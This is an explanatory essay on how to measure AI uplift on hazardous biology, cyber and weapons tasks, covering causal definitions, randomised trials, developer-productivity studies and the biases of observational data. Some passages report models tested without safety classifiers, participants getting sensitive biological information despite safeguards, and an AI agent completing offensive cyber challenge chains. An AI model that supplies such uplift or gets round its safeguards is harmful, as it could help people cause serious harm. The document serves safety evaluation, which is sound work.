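# Estimating how much AI assistance helps people succeed at hazardous tasks from records of users and non-users

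## What is uplift, and what comparison would measure it?

In AI safety research, uplift is how much AI assistance changes a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with using only the other tools available. The term is used most often for hazardous tasks, such as steps towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack, where the worry is that a chatbot could help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. AI developers have written the idea into their safety commitments. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and lists similar pledges from Anthropic and Google.

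A model can produce dangerous text and still give little uplift. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model and usually stop once they get it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reports of such exercises rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare how often people succeed with AI and how often the same people would have succeeded without it. They usually do this with a randomised trial, but they can also try to use observational data, meaning records of people who decided for themselves whether to use AI.

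### Rival uses of the word

Not everybody uses "uplift" in this sense. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, compared the definitions of leading organisations and found that they contradict one another. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for improvements between model versions rather than in human performance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked software workers about two kinds of uplift, in speed and in the value of what they produce.

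The word "uplift" also implies an improvement, but the causal effect it names can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run "human uplift studies" and call that label a misnomer, because some of the studies find no gain from AI.

Some researchers also apply the word "uplift" to before-and-after comparisons and observational data. As Gipiškis and colleagues warn in their glossary, a study that reports "uplift" may therefore not have identified a causal effect, meaning that its design and assumptions may not be enough to separate the effect of AI from other differences between the people compared.

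### One person, two outcomes

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes. For one person attempting one task, let Y(1) be the result of the attempt with AI and Y(0) the result of the same attempt without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of AI on this person is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 for someone who succeeds only with AI, −1 for someone who fails only because of bad AI advice, and 0 for someone whose result would be the same either way. The average effect over a group is the group's success rate if everyone in it used AI, minus its success rate if no one did.

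Nobody can observe one person's result both with and without AI assistance. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this general problem the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can never observe the counterfactual, which here is the score the same child would have had after spending that year on the standard programme.

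Having the same person try a task twice, first without AI and then with it, would measure uplift only under two conditions, which Holland sets out. The timing of an attempt must make no difference, and the first attempt must not affect the second. Both conditions are plausible for flicking a light switch, but much less plausible for learning a difficult procedure, because the person comes to the second attempt with practice. Researchers therefore mostly settle for averages, using some people to estimate success with AI and others to estimate success without it.

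The notation also relies on two conditions, which the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) spells out. "Using AI" must mean one well-defined thing, and one person's use must not change another person's result. Real AI use can violate both conditions. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that providers change models in the middle of a study, often without notice. And a user who tells a non-user what the chatbot explained raises that non-user's chance of success.

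### Whose uplift?

An average depends on whom it covers, and safety decisions call for different averages.

The average effect on everyone, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average, compares a world in which a whole population uses AI with one in which nobody does. It suits the question of how many more people could do the task if a model were released so widely that nearly anyone might use it.

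The effect on users, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], is the same average taken only over people who chose to use AI (A = 1). It measures how much AI has already added to what its users achieve, and so how many successes would disappear if the developer withdrew the model. Observational data suit this quantity best because the records already show how users did with AI, so we only have to infer how they would have done without it.

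Wang, Nianogo and Arah (2017), in *G-computation of average treatment effects on the treated and the untreated*, note that the effect on everyone is a weighted average of the effect on users and the effect on non-users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people use AI, that it raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, and that it would raise the other 800 people's chance by 2.5 points. The effect on everyone is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 points. Using the users' 10 points to forecast the effect of general release would give a figure 2.5 times too high. The two figures are the same if AI helps everyone equally, but people who expect a lot from AI are probably more likely to use it, and some of them will benefit a lot.

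The third quantity is the average effect in a small group of concern, such as people with harmful intent and little training. Most misuse policy is about whether the model enables people to succeed who would otherwise have failed. A population average can hide a large effect in this group. If 5 people in 1,000 belong to it and AI raises their chance of success by 40 percentage points, they add only 0.2 points to the population average. The group is also hard to study directly because researchers cannot recruit malicious actors. Paskov and colleagues describe how researchers instead rely on students, professionals or domain experts whose motives and constraints differ from those of a real attacker.

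A trial usually assigns access to AI, and some participants with access hardly use it. A simple comparison of the trial's two groups therefore gives the effect of offering AI, which Gipiškis and colleagues separate from the effect among people who actually use it. Records of users and non-users concern use, so they can give a different number from a trial even when both are correct.

### Difference or ratio?

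Uplift can be a difference between two chances of success or a ratio of them. Donald Rubin's *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) allows either as a definition of a causal effect. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to grasp and has no units, which allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways. They define U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no gain, and 5 means a fivefold gain.

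The two scales can rank the same cases in opposite orders.

| Group (invented figures) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 20 |
| Trained people | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7 | 200 |
| People with no chance unaided | 0% | 2% | 2 points | infinite | 20 |

AI helps the novices more if uplift is measured as a ratio, but it helps the trained people ten times as much if uplift is measured as a difference. The same ambiguity arises in medicine. In the Pfizer/BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine trial that *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* works through, 9 of 19,965 vaccinated volunteers fell ill, compared with 169 of 20,172 who received a placebo. The rate of illness was about 95% lower in the vaccinated group in relative terms, and 0.8 percentage points lower in absolute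 terms.

The difference is the more useful of the two for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who make an attempt gives the number of extra successes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this additive approach, first estimating the risk without language models and then the marginal risk that their use adds. But group size can reverse the ranking again. If 100,000 novices and 1,000 trained people made an attempt, the small gain among novices would produce 2,000 extra successes, while the large gain among trained people would produce 200.

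The ratio also has a ceiling when performance is measured as a chance of success, because that chance cannot exceed 100%. People who already succeed 30% of the time cannot show a ratio above about 3.3, even if AI made success certain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest uplift of safety concern and give U ≥ 5 as an example, but that threshold would miss everyone with a baseline above 20%. The ratios in their table of published studies run from 0.94 to 2.5, but those come from scores for things like written plans and answers to research questions, so they are not ratios of chances of success. Score ratios also depend on the marking scheme. Giving every participant ten extra points would shrink the ratio but leave the difference unchanged.

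When the baseline is zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish a rise from 0% to 0.1% from a rise from 0% to 90%. It can also easily be a false alarm, because a group with no successes may still have some chance of succeeding. If none of 50 people succeed, their true chance could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 8 people, the group size in one of the Anthropic studies in the table, it could be as high as 31%. It is safest to report both success rates, with their uncertainty, so that readers can compute either measure.

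### Without AI, but with what else?

Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. For uplift, the other cause is the baseline, the resources people have without AI. Suppose 50% of a group succeeds with a chatbot, while 30% would succeed with textbooks and a search engine and 5% with nothing. The uplift is 20 percentage points against the first baseline and 45 against the second. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the comparison group web search, documentation and the other resources people normally have, since withholding them would inflate the measured uplift.

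This baseline is becoming harder to define. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an "internet only" group may be getting AI help anyway. Observational data have a similar problem, because someone missing from one company's logs may be using a rival's chatbot. A comparison based on those logs would then measure the advantage of one AI system over another.

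Researchers also usually measure uplift on a safe proxy task, because they can't ethically ask participants to carry out a dangerous one. Often, researchers don't know how well success on the proxy predicts success on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and tools they need, computing how similar a proxy is to its target, and testing whether uplift on one correlates with uplift on the other. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is lenient because it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The test would also require measuring uplift on the target, which the proxy is meant to avoid, so they suggest starting with pairs of similar tasks and extending the result from there. In their worked example, a proxy has an 88% probability of being valid, but they assumed the parameters for illustration.

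Proxies also narrow the question a study can answer. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a study has to restrict participants to a particular pathway to study anything, and that finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on other pathways.

### Random assignment and self-selection

Once a researcher has chosen a group, a baseline and a task, they still have to use other people's results to estimate how the group would have done on average without AI. How reliable that estimate is depends on why those other people didn't have AI. If a coin toss decides who gets AI, access is unrelated to skill, motivation or any other trait, recorded or not. In a large enough sample, the two groups would have done about equally well without AI, so the gap between them estimates the average effect among the people who took part. If people choose for themselves, the gap is the effect on users plus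 the difference between how users and non-users would have done had neither group used AI. For example, suppose users succeed 40% of the time and non-users 20%. If the users are keener and more skilled, and would have succeeded 35% of the time without AI, then AI accounts for 5 points of the gap and the differences between the groups account for the other 15. The records show the 40% and the 20%, but not the 35% that users would have achieved without AI.

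Researchers disagree about whether such records can support causal claims. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that usage logs support only claims of correlation, and that causal claims require randomisation. Wang and colleagues represent the more permissive tradition of epidemiology, in which observational data can yield a causal effect under stated assumptions. The first assumption is that comparable people exist among both users and non-users (overlap). The second is that, among people with the same covariates (recorded traits such as experience), the choice to use AI is unrelated to how well they would have done without it (no hidden confounding). Analysts can partly check the first assumption against the data, but not the second, because it concerns traits that nobody recorded.

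## Why look beyond randomised trials?

A randomised trial is the obvious way to measure uplift on a hazardous task, because random assignment keeps unrecorded differences between people from biasing the comparison. Researchers have run several such trials on safe stand-ins for biological and cyber attacks. Most of the estimates are imprecise, and they come from volunteers using models that developers have since replaced.

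### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

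The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. These results make a very large average effect unlikely, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

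The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Starting from a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

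Finer measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), though they chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But attendance came after random assignment, so excluding the absentees, about a sixth of each group, can bring back differences between the groups that random assignment had removed.

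Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that used the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA-assembly task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires only a computer. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

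The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the failure to wrong advice from the models. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

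The 41% is best read as an upper estimate, because those 29 people were not chosen at random, and those who picked the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis covers only the group with AI, so it helps to explain the failures but gives no new estimate of uplift. This kind of planning remains difficult even for newer models. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of DNA-assembly design tasks, the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that require a complete protocol. With ten attempts at each, it still failed to solve 14 of 50.

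*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The gap on the first attempt is 40 percentage points, but with groups this small its 95% interval runs from about −16 to +73. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

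Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that aiming for statistical significance makes little sense in such studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how AI helps at every step of a task. Detailed records help explain a result, as the SecureBio reanalysis shows, but a developer who has promised to act when uplift passes some threshold still needs a numerical estimate of uplift.

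### Tasks on a computer

Studies that need no laboratory can collect many more results from each person, and one of them found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their accuracy was a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. The paper's headline result is that people with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

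The design was only partly random. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so each person could be compared with themselves. The other 47 worked in one condition, usually on a single task. AI gave no gain on one benchmark, where the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information, and it would shrink for anyone who already had good sources. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the same models could give more uplift to people who used them better.

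Amazon's study is the largest on weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as "material", a gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an earlier one. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and they no longer did after Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study measured only how experts rated them on paper.

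In cybersecurity trials, participants can carry out real attacks on a practice system. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set everyone three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

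Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. RAND's summary gives no intervals, but if about half of the participants were novices, the margin of error on the 18 points would be roughly 20 points either way. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, since AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. They also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this compares only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people did. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, so the estimates measure the models together with their safeguards.

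### What the trials leave open

RAND published this trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models carry out tasks by themselves, had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. It used models available in April 2026 and simple prompts that contained no expert knowledge. The trial had correctly found that chatbots of 2025 rarely got people through the harder chains, but by the time RAND published that finding, anyone able to install Claude Code could complete them. The practice systems had no active defenders, so the Claude Code result doesn't show that real attacks would go as smoothly.

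Trials are slow to run. METR (2026), which helped set up the Active Site trial, reports that the work took a team of four more than a year, and that skilled organisers are scarcer than money. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can rerun a benchmark when a new model appears, while a trial needs a new group of people. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The practitioners did not expect three of the studies to be published, because of commercial or security concerns.

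People's skill with AI changes as well. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners may show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, and that the same people might do much better six months later. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, even after four hours of training in using AI. Another practitioner complained that studies confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions about releasing a model often depend on that later skill, which a trial conducted at release can't measure.

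The trials allow much less time than a determined person could spend. RAND's participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, and Amazon's had six hours to write a first plan. This could bias the result in either direction. If AI mainly helps people get started, those without it may catch up later, and a short trial will overstate the lasting effect. In the Los Alamos trial, the gap between people with and without AI halved when they got a second attempt. But if AI helps people get through long and difficult procedures, a short trial will end before the benefit appears.

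The volunteers also know whether they have AI, and they may work harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it. None of them is trying to cause harm. Someone determined to do so may try more approaches and work around refusals, or may already have skills that leave less for AI to add. The task also differs from a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and its participants did the steps as separate exercises instead of one continuous project.

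### METR's trial of software developers

The trials above could find people willing to work without AI. METR found this difficult when it tried to measure the productivity of software developers. The developers' work was harmless, but the same problem could arise in any uplift trial.

METR ran a first trial from February to June 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. It began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) describes data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. Developers chose tasks from their own work and described each one in advance. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for the task, and they recorded how long it took.

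| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR does not trust the newer estimates. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One told METR, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours without AI.

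The random draw still worked for the tasks that developers submitted, but they held back the tasks that AI would have sped up most. Suppose that AI cuts the time by 50% on 30 tasks and by 5% on another 70 of equal length. The average saving across all 100 is 18.5%. If developers hold back the 30, even a perfectly run trial will give an estimate of 5%.

Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the slowest tasks, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how much time they had spent on any one task.

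METR thinks these effects make its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, though the missing developers include the keenest users of AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speedup of about 6% across the whole sample, which rose to about 20% after filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values. The 20% figure shows how far selection could move the estimate, and the paper does not offer it as a best guess.

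Trials of hazardous tasks are open to the same kind of selection. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as any randomised trial must. That may have excluded few people in 2025, but as AI becomes part of how students and programmers work, the people who refuse will increasingly be those who rely on it most. METR also expects trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing the tasks without AI will keep growing.

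METR listed six ways forward. Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from holding tasks back, but the mix of work would be less natural. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would also prevent this, but more would refuse to join and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use questionnaires, although developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The fifth approach is to test AI agents on their own. The sixth is to use observational data, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

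### The case for observational data, and its price

Observational data are attractive mainly for their scale. If 1% of people succeed at a hazardous task without AI and 2% with it, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory trial has come near that size, but a widely used AI service easily gains that many users. METR estimates that Claude Code alone writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Collecting observational data also costs little compared with recruiting and paying volunteers.

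The records also show people pursuing their own goals for as long as they choose, including people who would never volunteer for a study. They can keep up with the technology too, since logs gathered this month reflect this month's models and how skilled people have become at using them. Paskov and colleagues heard a suggestion that researchers could approximate a trial by studying periods when a company releases a product to some users before others.

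The drawback of such records is that the people in them decided for themselves whether to use AI. A 72-hour hacking contest called NeuroGrid, described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, illustrates the problem. Among teams that tried at least one challenge, about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. This 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, much smaller than any in RAND's trial. But teams that had set up a working AI agent before the contest may have been more skilled or more committed than the rest, in which case AI doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap also shrinks to 23 points, with success rates of about 56% and 33%, if we include teams that registered but attempted nothing.

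Self-selection can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Within the AI group of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues compared heavy and light users and found no clear relation between use and success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). They took this to suggest that using AI more doesn't by itself help much. But the trial randomised only access to AI, and participants chose how much to use it. If people who were struggling asked more questions, heavy users would tend to be those having more difficulty, and the comparison could miss a real benefit.

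A contest with ten times as many teams would cut the margin of error from about 9 points to 3, but it would not reduce the bias from any difference in skill between teams that used AI and teams that did not.

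## What must be recorded about users, non-users and outcomes?

The contents of the records determine how much of this bias an analyst can remove. For everyone in a position to try the task, the analyst needs to know whether and how they used AI, what they were like before they started using it, and whether they succeeded. An AI company's logs usually cover only AI use, and only by its own customers.

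### What counts as using AI

An analyst could count people as users if they have ever opened a chatbot, if they use one heavily, or if they used one on the task itself. The choice affects the result because someone who uses a chatbot every day, but never for the task, has had no help with it. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% for people who use it on the task, but only half of the recorded users do so. Even if users and non-users are otherwise alike, users as a whole will succeed 15% of the time, and the measured effect will be 5 percentage points instead of 10.

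The amount of use can also vary widely among people with the same access. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An analyst who knew only whether each person had used AI would have to treat these people alike. Knowing total use is not much better, because people may use AI more when their work is going badly. A dated log shows whether heavy use came before a difficulty or in response to it.

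The records also need to identify the model version, since the model's name may not be enough. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some people get the new version first, "using AI" means different things for different users. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. On a commercial service, the people with the newest model are often those who pay for it, so differences in outcomes between versions may partly reflect differences in motivation.

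Safeguards are part of the treatment too. Aguirre and colleagues report that in RAND's cyber trial, 40% of the people whose requests the models refused needed three or more follow-ups. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. An estimate from one of these settings doesn't apply directly to another, and records from a public service can't show what its model would add for someone who got around the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting which models people had, whether safeguards were on, what extra tools came with the models, and how much experience people had with AI. The extra tools can matter a great deal. Sperisen and colleagues found that an AI agent completed attacks that nearly everyone using a chatbot had failed to complete.

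### Who counts as a non-user

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult even in trials. Researchers call it contamination when people in that group use AI directly, and spillover when they get its help through other people. Although Active Site blocked AI tools and banned their use outside study hours, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI later reported using it occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group avoid Google's AI summaries and tracked every use of the study's own AI platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere.

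Analysts of observational data can't block access to other AI tools, so contamination is likely to be worse than in an experiment. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time with AI and 10% without it, and 40% of the apparent non-users use a rival's chatbot that is just as good. The apparent non-users will then succeed 14% of the time, and the gap will be 6 points instead of 10. In general, if a share *c* of the comparison group gets the same help from elsewhere, the gap shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the true effect. This makes AI look less helpful than it is, so a small gap in one company's data is weak evidence that AI adds little.

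The best remedy is to ask people about every AI tool they used, including AI summaries in search results. Some may not want to admit using AI, especially if a contest or course banned it. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that trials end with an "amnesty" in which participants can report breaking the rules without penalty. Organisers of contests and courses could do the same.

Real non-users pose a different problem, because they may differ from users in more than their use of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and about half said they never use chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most of these people are not interested and have no plans to start soon. Pew also found that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with about four in ten or fewer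 of those under 50. According to The Next Web (2026), 60% of non-users cite lack of interest rather than lack of access or ability. This makes uplift harder to estimate, because people who went without AI only because it was unavailable where they lived might otherwise resemble users, while people with no interest in AI may also differ in their interest in technical work.

Most of these adults would be a poor comparison group anyway, because they would never attempt a technical task. It would be better to compare people in a position to attempt the same task, such as students on a course or entrants to a contest. But AI use is probably much more common in such groups, and it is growing. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 students on a programming course use AI. The other 50 might distrust it, which could bias the estimate either way. They might be so good that they don't need it, which would make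 AI look less helpful than it is, or they might hardly be taking part, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Fifty students are also too few for a precise estimate. If 20% of them succeed, the margin of error on that figure alone is about 11 percentage points.

### Recording traits before use begins

Analysts need to measure covariates such as skill before anyone starts using AI, because AI can change them. Suppose a group of users all start out unskilled, and AI teaches half of them enough to become skilled. If skilled people succeed 40% of the time and unskilled people 10%, the users' success rate rises from 10% to 25%. An analyst who measures skill afterwards and compares users with non-users of the same skill level will find no difference, because adjusting for skill removes the 15-point gain that came from improving it.

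Attitudes can also change during a study. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. A survey of enthusiasm for AI at the end of the trial would therefore have partly measured the effect of having had access to it. Hong and colleagues ran their baseline surveys at the fifth of 39 sessions, after work had begun. The delay matters little for a randomised comparison, or for a stable trait such as previous laboratory experience, but it would be a weakness in an observational study that relied on answers about confidence or motivation.

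Records need to show when each person started the project, first used AI and gave up, because people who give up early may never have time to become users. Suppose that 1,000 people start a long project and 400 give up in the first week. Half of the remaining 600 start using AI in the second week, and 20% of each half succeed. An analyst who counts everyone who ever used AI as a user will find that 60 of 300 users succeeded (20%), compared with 60 of 700 non-users (8.6%). AI seems to more than double the success rate although it has no effect, because the 400 people who gave up early all count as non-users. With the dates, analysts can avoid this error by comparing each person who starts using AI with non-users who are still working on the project at that moment.

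### Successes that nobody records

An AI company can read a user's conversations, but it usually can't tell what the user did next. In the Active Site trial, success meant outcomes such as growing healthy cells or assembling the right piece of DNA, which staff had to check with laboratory instruments because chat logs couldn't confirm them. The company also has no records of people who attempted the same task without its product. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and teams who track cyber threats build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. This would help connect use with outcomes, but to estimate uplift, the database would also have to cover attackers who did not use AI, and failed attempts by both users and non-users.

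Linking the records can introduce detection bias, which arises when investigators are more likely to notice success in one group than in the other. Suppose that users and non-users both succeed 10% of the time. If investigators record half of the users' successes but only a quarter of the non-users', the recorded success rates will be 5% and 2.5%, and users will seem twice as likely to succeed. The recorded ratio of success rates is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, so adding more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

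AI users could be easier to detect than non-users because they leave conversations that a company can search and pass on to the police, while someone working from textbooks leaves no such record. They could also be harder to detect if AI helps them avoid notice. Even if investigators detect the same share of successes in both groups, missing the rest shrinks the difference between the recorded success rates. If the true rates are 20% and 10% and investigators record a quarter of all successes, the recorded rates are 5% and 2.5%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

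The surest protection is to check everyone's result in the same way, with assessors who don't know who used AI, as Active Site did. A contest can come close to this because its organisers set everyone the same challenges. Where investigators can't check everyone, they could thoroughly examine a random sample from each group to estimate how many successes are missing from the ordinary records.

False alarms can also distort the estimate, especially when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 succeeds, and that investigators wrongly record a success for 1 in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 people they will record about 11 successes, only one of them real. If AI doubles the true rate, the recorded count rises from about 11 to about 12, so the doubling looks like an increase of about 9%.

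### When success is very rare

Serious misuse may be so rare that even perfect records contain no successes. If none of *n* people succeed, the upper 95% limit on their true chance of success is the value of *p* at which this result would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large groups, the limit is about 3/*n*. With no successes among 3,000 people, it is about 0.1%, which would still allow about 100 successes if 100,000 similar people made an attempt.

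Comparing two small chances takes far more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₀ and *p*₁ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people. For a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, this comes to roughly 235,000 per group. Groups of that size would produce about 24 successes without AI and 47 with it. The number of successes largely determines the precision, so missing some of them is expensive. If investigators recorded only a quarter of the successes in each group, they would need about 940,000 people per group.

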